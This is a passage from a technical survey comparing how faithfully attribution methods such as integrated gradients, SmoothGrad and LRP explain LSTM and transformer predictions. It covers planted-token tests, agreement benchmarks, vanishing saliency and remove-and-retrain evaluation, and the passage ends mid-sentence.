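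The same check applies to the bracket task. The LSTM keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack, with the latest on top, and its units are so saturated that all three gradient-based methods, including IG, gave only zero scores. The zeros are genuine for plain gradients, but the exact IG scores can't all be zero, because they must add up to the difference between the correct bracket's logit on the real input (about 0.76) and on the all-zero reference (0). LRP did best, highlighting the matching bracket and giving the other unclosed brackets smaller scores the deeper they were in the stack.

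LRP has a different problem with saturation. In the counting task, it gave zero to every symbol in an opening stretch with equal numbers of *a*s and *b*s. The counter is back at zero after such a stretch, and LRP passes relevance to earlier steps in proportion to the value they pass on. Hao tested this on 1,000 strings that each contained such a stretch, making the gates less saturated so that the counter no longer returned exactly to zero. LRP gave the whole stretch zero in 99.8% of the strings at $m = 12$ and in 22% at $m = 7$, where the LSTM still classified every string correctly. At $m = 4$ this fell to 0.2%, but accuracy also fell to 90.1%.

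### What is the correct heatmap?

These results count as failures only if the expected heatmaps are right, which is debatable for the automaton LSTM. When it reads the *b* of *aacb*, it has already erased everything that the earlier symbols wrote to the cell state. Those symbols now affect only which unit is active, so it is unclear whether they should still receive credit.

If a heatmap is meant to explain the answer, its scores should reflect which symbols determine that answer. *aacb* is True because an *a* comes before a *b*, however a network works it out. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) makes this idea exact by finding the smallest sets of symbols that guarantee the automaton's answer whatever the remaining symbols are. Each symbol's score is the fraction of these sets that contain it. For *aacb* there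 are two such sets, the first *a* with the *b* and the second *a* with the *b*, so each *a* scores 0.5, the *c* scores 0 and the *b* scores 1. This agrees with Hao's expectation, and IG's scores on the counter LSTM have almost the same proportions.

The expected pattern looks less natural if the heatmap is meant to describe the computation. The first *a* moves the automaton to a new state, the second leaves it there, and the *c* moves it again, since a later *d* would now complete *cd*. A record of what each symbol did would include the *c* and leave out the second *a*. Cuartas Granada and colleagues argue that such a record is a poor explanation of the answer. In their example, an automaton accepts *bbbbb* and reaches its accepting state after two symbols. This suggests that the first two *b*s are the reason, but the automaton accepts any five-symbol word with a *b* in third place.

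LRP and gradient × input give all the credit to the last symbol, which is hard to defend on either reading. The string *cccb* also ends in *b*, but its answer is False because the earlier symbols left the automaton in a state from which *b* opens a different gate. A user who saw only the *b* highlighted would draw the wrong conclusion about both the answer and the mechanism.

Even a complete description of the network does not determine the attribution scores. The Shapley value, another standard way to divide credit, averages a symbol's effect over all orders of restoring the symbols. If True counts as 1, anything else counts as 0, and a zero vector stands for a missing symbol, the Shapley values for *aacb* are 1/6, 1/6, 0 and 2/3 in the counter LSTM and 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in the automaton LSTM. The two LSTMs give the same outputs on real strings but respond differently to the zero vectors,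 so implementation invariance does not require their scores to be equal. Scores meant to describe behaviour on real strings have to be computed without these zero vectors.

Even when only real symbols are used, the explanation still depends on which replacements are allowed. In another example from Cuartas Granada and colleagues, the *e* in *ceccd* is enough to explain why an automaton rejects the word if each of the other symbols can be replaced only by a single symbol. If longer strings can replace them, the explanation must also include the *c* after the *e*.

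Exact scores are also impractical to compute for most trained networks. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing Shapley values with a fixed reference input takes polynomial time for weighted automata, which multiply a state vector by one matrix per symbol. For recurrent networks with ReLU units, the problem is coNP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

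### Planting shortcuts in real text

Hand-built LSTMs are also very different from networks trained on text. The experiment by Bastings and colleagues is a compromise between the two. The network learns its weights from mostly real data, but artificial tokens determine the label of some texts, so the experimenters know which tokens the network must rely on for those texts.

Bastings and colleagues used short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted the artificial tokens into the copies at random positions, and set the labels by one of three rules:

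- **Single token.** One token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues give the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which has label 0 because "zeroa" comes before "onea". For the rules with two relevant tokens, they also put single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label. This prevented the network from using one token alone as the signal, or as a sign that the text was artificial.

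After confirming that the network relied on the tokens, they scored each attribution method by its precision, the share of the relevant tokens that it ranked first (for the first rule) or in the top two (for the others). The table shows the precision for a bidirectional LSTM. Each cell gives the results for the short sentences, the long reviews and the comments, in that order. LIME, the last method, masks random sets of words and fits a linear model to the network's predictions.

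| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |
| IG, logit, zero reference | 1.00, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.95 | 0.83, 0.80, 0.95 |
| IG, probability, zero reference | 0.93, 0.78, 1.00 | 0.69, 0.66, 0.93 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.87 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
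| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.66, 0.85 | 0.85, 0.80, 0.66 |

When IG explains the logit, it nearly always finds a single relevant token. With two relevant tokens, it does better than gradient × input in three of the six cases and worse in the other three. Explaining the probability gives the same or lower precision in all nine cases, contrary to Lerma and Lucas's general preference for probabilities. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed the LSTM's results by at most 3%, so IG's errors in this experiment are evidently not caused by too few steps.

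The gradient norm reaches a precision of only about 0.5 on the pairs, which means it usually finds one token and misses the other. It looks better when Bastings and colleagues measure how far down the ranking a reader must go to find both tokens. For the token-in-context rule on long reviews, the average position was 22 for the gradient norm, 118 for IG with the logit and 212 for gradient × input. The signed methods may be giving one of the two tokens a negative score, which would put it near the bottom. The third token in this rule is required for both labels and favours neither, so its proper sign is unclear. It resembles the *a* in Hao's counter LSTM, which only opens a gate for another symbol.

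The ranking of the methods changes completely with the network. On BERT, the gradient norm had a precision between 0.87 and 1.00 in all nine cases, while gradient × input never exceeded 0.59. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, make its gradients less noisy. They recommend the gradient norm only for finding simple token combinations in BERT. In the first version of the paper, they advise repeating the test for every new combination of task and model.

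The correct answer is known only for the planted tokens. A method that finds "zeroa" may still give wrong attributions when an LSTM combines dozens of weak cues in an ordinary review. The results come from one trained network per setting, and the comparison does not include SmoothGrad.

### Later versions of both ideas

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) argues that tests with planted tokens cover only extreme shortcuts, and introduces a dataset with milder ones whose effect is known. Real cues seldom determine the label completely. For example, an actor's name may just be more common in good reviews. But the correct ranking of words is less certain with such a cue, because the model may rely on the name in one review and on the rest of the text in another.

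*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses a similar idea for image classifiers and varies the shortcut's strength over four levels. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on clean images falls, and the scores for real visual concepts should fall too. For one method on photographs of faces, these scores rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.84. Varying the shortcut's strength tests the size of the scores, which precision among the top tokens does not.

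Work on networks with a known computation has moved to transformers. *Tracr* (2023) compiles a short program directly into transformer weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains that such a transformer can be used to check whether other tools explain it correctly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes larger collections, including 86 programs whose compiled transformers are supposed to resemble trained ones more closely. *Tracr* warns that results on compiled models may not carry over to real ones. The same caution applies to Hao's LSTMs, whose gates are far more saturated than training normally makes them.

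## Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on next-word prediction

Planted tokens provide a known answer, but only for networks trained on altered text. For ordinary text, grammar can provide an expected answer. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because its subject, "link", is singular. A parser can find the subject automatically. If a network predicts the verb's form correctly, a good attribution method should give "link" the highest score.

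Poerner and colleagues applied this test to recurrent networks that read the words before a verb and predict only whether the verb is singular or plural. The sentences came from Wikipedia, and the networks got about 1.4 million right and 20,000 wrong.

Their other test used hybrid documents. They shuffled the sentences of a test set, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each mixture. If the network assigned a mixture to the electronics newsgroup, the highest-scored word should come from an electronics post. They preferred this to human annotation, which can miss clues that a network uses. For example, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup data, 11 of them in electronics posts, so a network can learn it as a sign of electronics. The human annotator did not mark it.

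The table gives the share of texts in which the highest-scored word was in the right place. The target score is the logit. The quasi-LSTM computes its gates from neighbouring words instead of the previous hidden state.

| Method | Newsgroup hybrids, LSTM | Subject, LSTM | Subject, GRU | Subject, quasi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
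| IG | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| LIMSSE | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Always the last word | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Random word | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The subject directly precedes the verb in about two thirds of the sentences, so always choosing the last word scores 0.66. On the LSTM, gradient × input is only seven points better than that, and the gradient norm is worse. LIMSSE does badly because it runs the network on snippets of at most six words, which can't reveal longer dependencies.

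Integrated gradients (IG) beat gradient × input at finding the subject on all three networks in the table, but hardly improved on it for the LSTM on hybrid newsgroup documents. Poerner and colleagues had blamed saturation for the gradient's failure on those documents and expected IG to fix the problem. They suggest that 50 steps may have been too few for IG.

### Cues, attractors and a new output layer

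Ding and Koehn applied the agreement test to large language models trained on Wikipedia articles: a three-layer LSTM, a four-layer QRNN (the family that includes the quasi-LSTM), and a 16-layer transformer. They compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with 30 noisy copies, and IG with 100 steps. All three methods used the dot product with the embedding to get one score per word, so the plain gradient here is gradient × input.

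They divided the nouns before the verb into cues, which have the same number as the correct verb, and attractors, which do not. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", "companies" is a cue, while "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors. With $C$ as the set of cues and $A$ as the set of attractors, a method passes on a correct prediction if

$$\max_{w \in C} R_w > \max_{w \in A} R_w$$

If the model predicts the wrong number, the inequality must be reversed. In both cases, the highest-scored noun must match the number the model predicted. This is easier than finding the subject among all the words, and a random ranking passes about half the time.

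The choice of verb also depends on more than grammatical number. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". "People" makes the verb plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing", so it could also deserve a high score.

To isolate agreement, Ding and Koehn replaced the model's output layer with a probe, a new linear layer that predicts only "singular" or "plural". They trained the probe on Wikipedia text and left the rest of the model unchanged. The gradient reaches the words only through the parts of the hidden state that the probe uses. For other texts, they trained a probe to predict whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine.

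The resulting scores explain the probe's prediction, not the language model's own choice of word. A probe may use information about grammatical number that the original output layer does not use. Yin and Neubig's contrastive target avoids this problem because it needs no new layer.

The test used four datasets:

| Dataset | Text before the prediction | Predicts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | Newspaper sentences | Number of a verb | 1,448 |
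| Syneval | Templates, e.g. "the consultant that loves the parents" | Number of a verb | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | Documents, usually several hundred words | Gender of a pronoun | 586 |
| Winobias | Templates, e.g. "The bride examined the son for injuries because" | Gender of a pronoun | 1,000 |

For the newspaper sentences, Ding and Koehn excluded cases in which the verb directly follows its subject, so choosing the last word no longer works. In the CoNLL documents, the person mentioned closest to the pronoun always has the wrong gender.

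### Which method passes more often?

| Model | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| LSTM | IG | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
| QRNN | Gradient × input | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
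| QRNN | IG | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| Transformer | Gradient × input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Transformer | IG | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

On the LSTM, SmoothGrad passes more often than IG on three of the four datasets, with the largest lead on the long documents. IG is slightly ahead on the fourth, newspaper sentences. On the QRNN, IG leads on three datasets, so the method that passes more often can differ even between two closely related recurrent models. On the transformer, SmoothGrad leads on all four datasets.

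Gradient × input does worse than chance on the LSTM. Each Syneval prefix has one cue and one attractor, so random scores would pass 50% of the time. Gradient × input has a pass rate of 0.304, which means it scores the attractor higher in 70% of cases, so its errors must be partly systematic. Saturation may contribute. Once a word has had its full effect, making its embedding slightly larger can change the output a little in the opposite direction, and the gradient measures only this small change.

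In newspaper text, the LSTM's mistakes were harder to explain than its correct predictions. IG passed the test for 86% of the correct predictions and 57% of the wrong ones, while SmoothGrad passed for 81% of the correct predictions and 63% of the wrong ones. This is a drawback for debugging, where the mistakes matter most. On Syneval, where the LSTM chose the wrong grammatical number in 40% of cases, SmoothGrad passed for 95% of both correct and wrong predictions.

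### Input and model consistency

The pass rates measure plausibility, because the expected answer comes from grammar and not from the model. Ding and Koehn therefore added two tests of faithfulness, which assume that scores should not change when the model's reasoning stays the same.

Input consistency compares the scores for two versions of a sentence, such as "The nun bought the son a gift because" and "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The swap keeps the genders, so the pattern of scores should stay the same. Model consistency compares a model's scores with those of a smaller model trained to imitate its outputs (distillation). The distilled LSTM had two layers instead of three and about 20% fewer parameters.

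The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the two sets of word scores (1 means they rise and fall together exactly) for the expected cases, in which the explained tag is correct. For Winobias, where either gender is possible, Ding and Koehn treated the feminine tag as correct.

| Model | Method | Input, Syneval | Input, Winobias | Distilled model, Penn Treebank | Distilled model, CoNLL |
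|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient × input | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.301 |
| LSTM | SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.190 |
| LSTM | IG | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.256 |
| QRNN | Gradient × input | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.147 |
| QRNN | SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| QRNN | IG | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.305 |
| Transformer | Gradient × input | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.289 |
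| Transformer | SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.688 |
| Transformer | IG | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.219 |

SmoothGrad has higher pass rates than IG on the LSTM, but IG is steadier. On Syneval, SmoothGrad nearly always ranks the right noun first, yet its scores change more after a harmless swap than those of gradient × input. Both are possible because the pass rule uses only the highest-scored cue and attractor, while the correlation covers every word.

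Some of this instability may come from SmoothGrad's random noise. With only 30 noisy copies, two runs on the same sentence would give somewhat different scores, whereas IG always gives the same ones. Correlating two such runs would show how much of the difference comes from the swapped words. The transformer results used the same number of copies and were much steadier, so noise can explain the LSTM results only if it disturbs the LSTM more, which it might because deviations accumulate in the cell state.

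A method can give consistent scores that are wrong. On the QRNN, gradient × input had the highest input consistency of the three methods for the expected Winobias cases, but it passed the agreement test on only 24% of the dataset. A method that scored words only by their position would have perfect input consistency on sentences of equal length, even though its scores would not explain the model's predictions.

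Model consistency rests on a weaker assumption, since two networks can produce similar outputs by different computations. Hao's two hand-built LSTMs gave identical answers, although one counted symbols and the other tracked states. A low correlation between attributions for the original and distilled models may therefore mean that the attribution method is unreliable, or that it correctly reflects a difference between the models.

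The distilled models seem to differ from the originals in more than size. With IG, the QRNN's pass rate on Syneval rose from 0.797 to 0.981 after distillation removed one of its four layers. Ding and Koehn also varied the transformer's depth and width and found no reliable pattern, so they recommend testing the exact model configuration a user wants to explain.

### Words other than the subject

Both versions of the agreement test assume that the model uses nouns as a grammarian would. Poerner and colleagues give the counterexample "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural but is not a noun. Ding and Koehn found another in the prefix "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The distilled transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, and all three methods gave their highest score to "recovery" instead of the subject,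 "fact". This counts as a pass because both nouns are singular. The agreement between the methods suggests, but does not prove, that the model used "recovery".

A model may also not need any noun to predict the verb's number. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM language model with a generalised form of contextual decomposition (CD) that can also isolate the contribution of the LSTM's biases. They used sentences such as "The boys near the car greet", with each noun either singular or plural.

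When they counted only the contributions of the LSTM's biases and initial state, the model chose the correct verb in at least 98.8% of sentences with a singular subject but at most 7% of those with a plural one. The singular was thus its default, and predicting a plural required evidence from the text. The plural forms of the tested verbs were over five times as common as the singular forms in the training data, so the default did not simply reflect frequency. The LSTM also had a masculine default for pronouns.

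Attributions for singular predictions are hard to grade when the LSTM defaults to the singular. If the biases alone favour "is", the subject may contribute little to the prediction, and a method that correctly gives it a small score could fail the test. IG with an all-zero reference has a related limitation, because its word scores leave out any preference for the singular that the biases create at that reference.

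The evidence for these defaults comes from an attribution method that could be wrong. Ordinary CD failed the subtraction check of Arras and colleagues, and the generalised version's results depend on how it splits the activation functions. On simple singular sentences, the subject's contribution without the biases gave the correct verb in 7.7% of cases with one way of splitting and 69.7% with another. Jumelet and colleagues report that the main conclusion held with both.

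### Fading scores in long texts

The transformer's lead over the recurrent models was greatest on the CoNLL documents, where its best method passed in 96% of cases, compared with 80% for the LSTM and 74% for the QRNN. The three models predicted the pronoun's gender about equally well, with accuracies between 71% and 76%. Ding and Koehn conjectured from these results that recurrence weakens gradients over many steps, a problem a transformer avoids because its attention connects distant words directly.

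Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already described such fading in LSTMs that classify time series. The gradient for the input at step $t$ contains one factor, $J_i = \partial h_i / \partial h_{i-1}$, for every later step $i$:

$$\nabla_{x_t} s = \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_T}\, J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

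If the terms that involve the recurrent weights die out, they approximate each factor by

$$J_i \approx o_i \odot (1-\tanh^2 c_i) \odot f_i$$

All three parts are at most 1, so their product shrinks as the distance grows. But the approximation overstates the loss along the cell state, because the output gate and the tanh reduce the gradient there only when the final cell state is read out. The forget gates act at every step, but with gates of 0.999, 74% of the direct influence remains after 300 steps. An LSTM can therefore preserve a distant word's gradient if it has learned to keep the relevant gates open.

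Ismail and colleagues tested the plain gradient on artificial 100-step series of random noise, in which a block of shifted values determined the class. With the block at steps 30 to 70, the LSTM was 98.6% accurate, so it must have used those steps, but the overlap between its gradient scores and the input values was 0.000. With the block in the last 30 steps, the overlap was 0.019. The overlap measure exaggerates the failure because it compares absolute sizes, so very small scores give an overlap near zero even if their order is right. With the block in the first 30 steps, the LSTM was only 53.4% accurate and had evidently not learned the task, so its scores can't be used to test for fading.

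Their experiment on brain scans is better evidence. In the recordings, a person performed a task and then rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, yet more than 70% of the LSTM's top-scored values came from the rest period. Removing the top 10% of values lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%. Removing the values that a modified network had scored highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so its own gradient scores had missed information that it used.

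The modified network was their proposed remedy, called input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives a weighted mixture of all inputs so far instead of only the current one. With $X_t$ as the matrix of these inputs, the mixture is

$$M_t = A_t X_t, \qquad A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big)$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The gradient can now reach an early input through the mixture at a late step without passing through all the steps between. The modified LSTM was 100% accurate for all three positions of the block, and its overlap was between 0.103 and 0.124. But this remedy replaces the model instead of improving the explanation of an existing one. The new model also has to keep all earlier inputs, so it loses the fixed-size state that makes an LSTM economical on long texts.

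Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared IG and SmoothGrad with other methods in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They replaced the highest-scored values with new draws from the distribution that generated the data, which avoids giving the model unfamiliar inputs. For the LSTM, no method was clearly better than a random ranking. This result is less discouraging for text than it looks, because the methods often found the right time steps but not the right values within them, and a word score needs only the time step. They also propose a remedy that leaves the model unchanged, which is to mask each step in turn, measure how much the whole heatmap changes, and rescale the scores accordingly. For a document of several hundred words, this requires several hundred extra heatmaps.

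Ding and Koehn's results with vector norms support the idea of fading in language models. For SmoothGrad on the CoNLL documents, they are:

| Model | Pass rate, correct predictions | Pass rate, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.234 | 0.829 |
| QRNN | 0.230 | 0.811 |
| Transformer | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| Always the nearest mention | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent models strongly favor the nearest mention, but the transformer does not. SmoothGrad with the dot product still passed the test on 77% of the LSTM's correct predictions. Signed scores can hide the fading of distant cues, because a nearby attractor with a negative score ranks below a distant cue with a tiny positive one. The pass rule therefore does not test whether the distant cue received enough credit.

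The LSTM's results may have other causes besides fading gradients. Ding and Koehn trained the LSTM with gradients that ran back through only about 140 words, while they trained the transformer on stretches of up to 3,072 tokens. The LSTM may have learned less about using distant names, in which case low scores for those names would be correct. IG's weak result on the documents could also come from using too few steps.

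### Agreement tests on newer models

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) repeated the agreement test on 29,000 natural sentences with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. They used the difference between two verb logits instead of a probe and checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. On the small version of GPT-2, gradient × input ranked the subject in the top two in 26% of sentences, no better than the 28% for random scores. On the smallest Llama model they tested, it did so in 37%, compared with 24% for random scores.

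The best method again depended on the model. ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions through a transformer's attention layers, found the subject in 87% of sentences on the small GPT-2 and 69% on the small Llama. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, found it in 71% on GPT-2 and 88% on Llama. AttnLRP divides relevance equally between the two factors of a product. On the sentiment LSTM, the same rule did no better than random removal.

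Errors in the expected answers can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark treated the first subject in each sentence as the correct one, even when the verb belonged to another. ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark and 0.81 with the corrected labels, where 1 means that the subject always ranks first.

Arras and colleagues left out IG and SmoothGrad because the methods' settings need tuning, and a user who does not know the correct explanation has nothing to tune them against. Ding and Koehn chose the noise level and the number of steps using a small development set, so their pass rates may be higher than a user could expect on unlabelled text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) includes IG in a test of next-word prediction on two versions of Gemma-2b, a transformer. It changes the input until the prediction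 flips, rather than relying on grammar for the expected answer, and tries to keep the altered text similar to the model's usual input.

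## Unfamiliar inputs after deletion, and retraining as a remedy

A deletion test treats a fall in the target score as evidence that the deleted words mattered. The standard objection is that the fall may have another cause:

1. Deleting words creates out-of-distribution inputs, such as sentences with half their words missing.
2. A model's output on such an input can fall just because the input is unfamiliar, whichever words are missing.
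3. A fall therefore does not show that the deleted words mattered.

Experiments on images strongly support step 2. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour. A trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the photographs, so the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to handle such inputs.

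Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) contest step 3 in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that the cause of a fall is unambiguous for one particular trained model. The tester replaced some words, and this changed the model's output. Training on such inputs might have led to a different reaction, but it would also have produced a different model.

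Hase and colleagues still object to unfamiliar inputs, for another reason. People expect word scores to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the data do little to determine how it responds to unfamiliar inputs, so its random initial weights and training settings have more influence. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation compares each word with the mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for the mask token, but the training data contain no labeled examples of that token. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because they convey something other than what their readers expect.

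Comparing each method with a random ranking does not fully solve the problem, because some rankings damage a text more than others. Deleting "very" and "charming" from a review usually leaves a grammatical sentence, while deleting "is" and "the" does not.

### Confident predictions from meaningless words

Unfamiliar inputs can also keep a model's confidence high when it should fall. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest gradient × input score for as long as the prediction stays the same. One of their networks answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a short paragraph. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the network gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

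They tested three networks and searched over several removal orders to find the shortest possible text. The table shows the average number of words left and how well people did the same tasks with the original and reduced texts.

| Task | Words left | Human score, original → reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 2.27 | 81 → 32 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.50 | 76 → 28 (follows), 55 → 53 (neutral), 76 → 61 (contradicts) |
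| Questions about a picture | 2.30 | 76 → 41 |

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training includes no inputs for which the network should be unsure, so it stays confident on nonsense. In another example, a paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The word "Broncos" had the lowest score. Without it, the question doesn't identify a team, but the network still gave the same answer with a confidence of about 0.9. The attribution method's low score was therefore accurate, since the network made little use of the word.

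An insertion test would give a high score to a ranking that put "did" first in the Tesla question, even though the network's answer to the full question may depend little on that word.

As a partial repair, Feng and colleagues trained the networks further to be unsure about reduced texts. With $\tilde x$ for a reduced text and $H$ for entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, the training maximises

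$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The reduced questions about paragraphs grew to 4.97 words, but the texts for the other two tasks grew by less than one word.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more radical remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

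1. Train a network and score every pixel of every training and test image.
2. In both sets, replace the highest-scored pixels of each image, for example the top 30%, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with that of a random ranking. A good ranking lowers accuracy more.

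The ROAR experiments used three photo datasets and five levels of removal, with five new networks trained at each level. Removing the pixels that the plain gradient or integrated gradients (IG) ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad was no better than random either, and its rankings were often worse than those from a single gradient.

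A variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random. Squaring discards the sign, so pixels with strongly negative gradients also rank high. But squaring without the noise brought only small gains.

A fall in accuracy after retraining is fairly clear evidence that the removed pixels contained useful information. If accuracy does not fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the removed pixels may have been useless or the remaining pixels may contain the same information.

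### Why the test for text is recursive

Text is often redundant. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier might rely on "great" and ignore "liked". A faithful method would rank "great" first and "liked" low. After ROAR masks "great", the retrained classifier can use "liked" instead, and accuracy stays high. ROAR would therefore give the method a poor score, even though it correctly described the original classifier. The same problem arises with the two substitutes in the three-word example of a deletion test.

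*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the scores after each retraining. Its recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, trains a new model, uses that model to score the remaining tokens, and repeats this until no tokens are left. In the example, the second model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method now ranks that word high. Steps of 10% can still miss some redundant words, but masking one token at a time would require too many training runs.

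They summarise the results in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the performance after masking a fraction $r$ of the tokens by score, and $b(r)$ the performance after masking the same fraction at random. The relative area between the curves is

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A random ranking scores 0%. A ranking whose first step destroyed all the information would score about 100%.

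The study covers RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM with attention, a layer that forms a weighted average of the hidden states at all positions. The attention weights can serve as word scores. The table gives the LSTM's RACU in percent, averaged over five runs. The bAbI tasks are artificial stories with questions that require information from one, two or three of the story's sentences.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient L2 norm | Gradient × input | IG |
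|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Full film reviews | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| Health records, diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| Health records, anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

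IG has the highest score on both sets of film reviews and the lowest on five of the other six datasets. Some differences are too small to matter. For example, the 95% confidence intervals of IG and attention overlap on the full film reviews. But IG scores clearly lower than attention on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, so a result from sentiment classification is weak evidence of how IG performs on other tasks.

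Results also depend on the model. On SNLI, IG scored −13.9% for the LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa. The LSTM's result is less alarming than it looks, because the test masks only one sentence of each pair and the other is often enough to predict the answer. With the first sentence fully masked, the LSTM still scored 67%, compared with 78% on the full input. Dividing by a possible fall of only 11 points magnifies small differences between rankings.

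On the diabetes records, which are long and repetitive, the gradient norm and gradient × input did better than random only when Madsen and colleagues recomputed the scores recursively. Their LSTM results do not include a deletion test without retraining, so we cannot tell from them whether retraining changes the ranking of methods on an LSTM.

### Objections to retraining

Retraining produces a new model, which may rely on different words than the model the scores are supposed to explain. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates methods on a model architecture, not on one trained model. This seriously limits the test's use in debugging, where a user wants to know why a particular model made a mistake. As with Hao's two hand-built LSTMs, a method that does well on one network may do badly on another that gives the same answers.

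ROAR also measures information in the data, which is not the same as what a model uses. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this point when it describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues offer in support of retraining illustrates the difference. Each input has 16 features,

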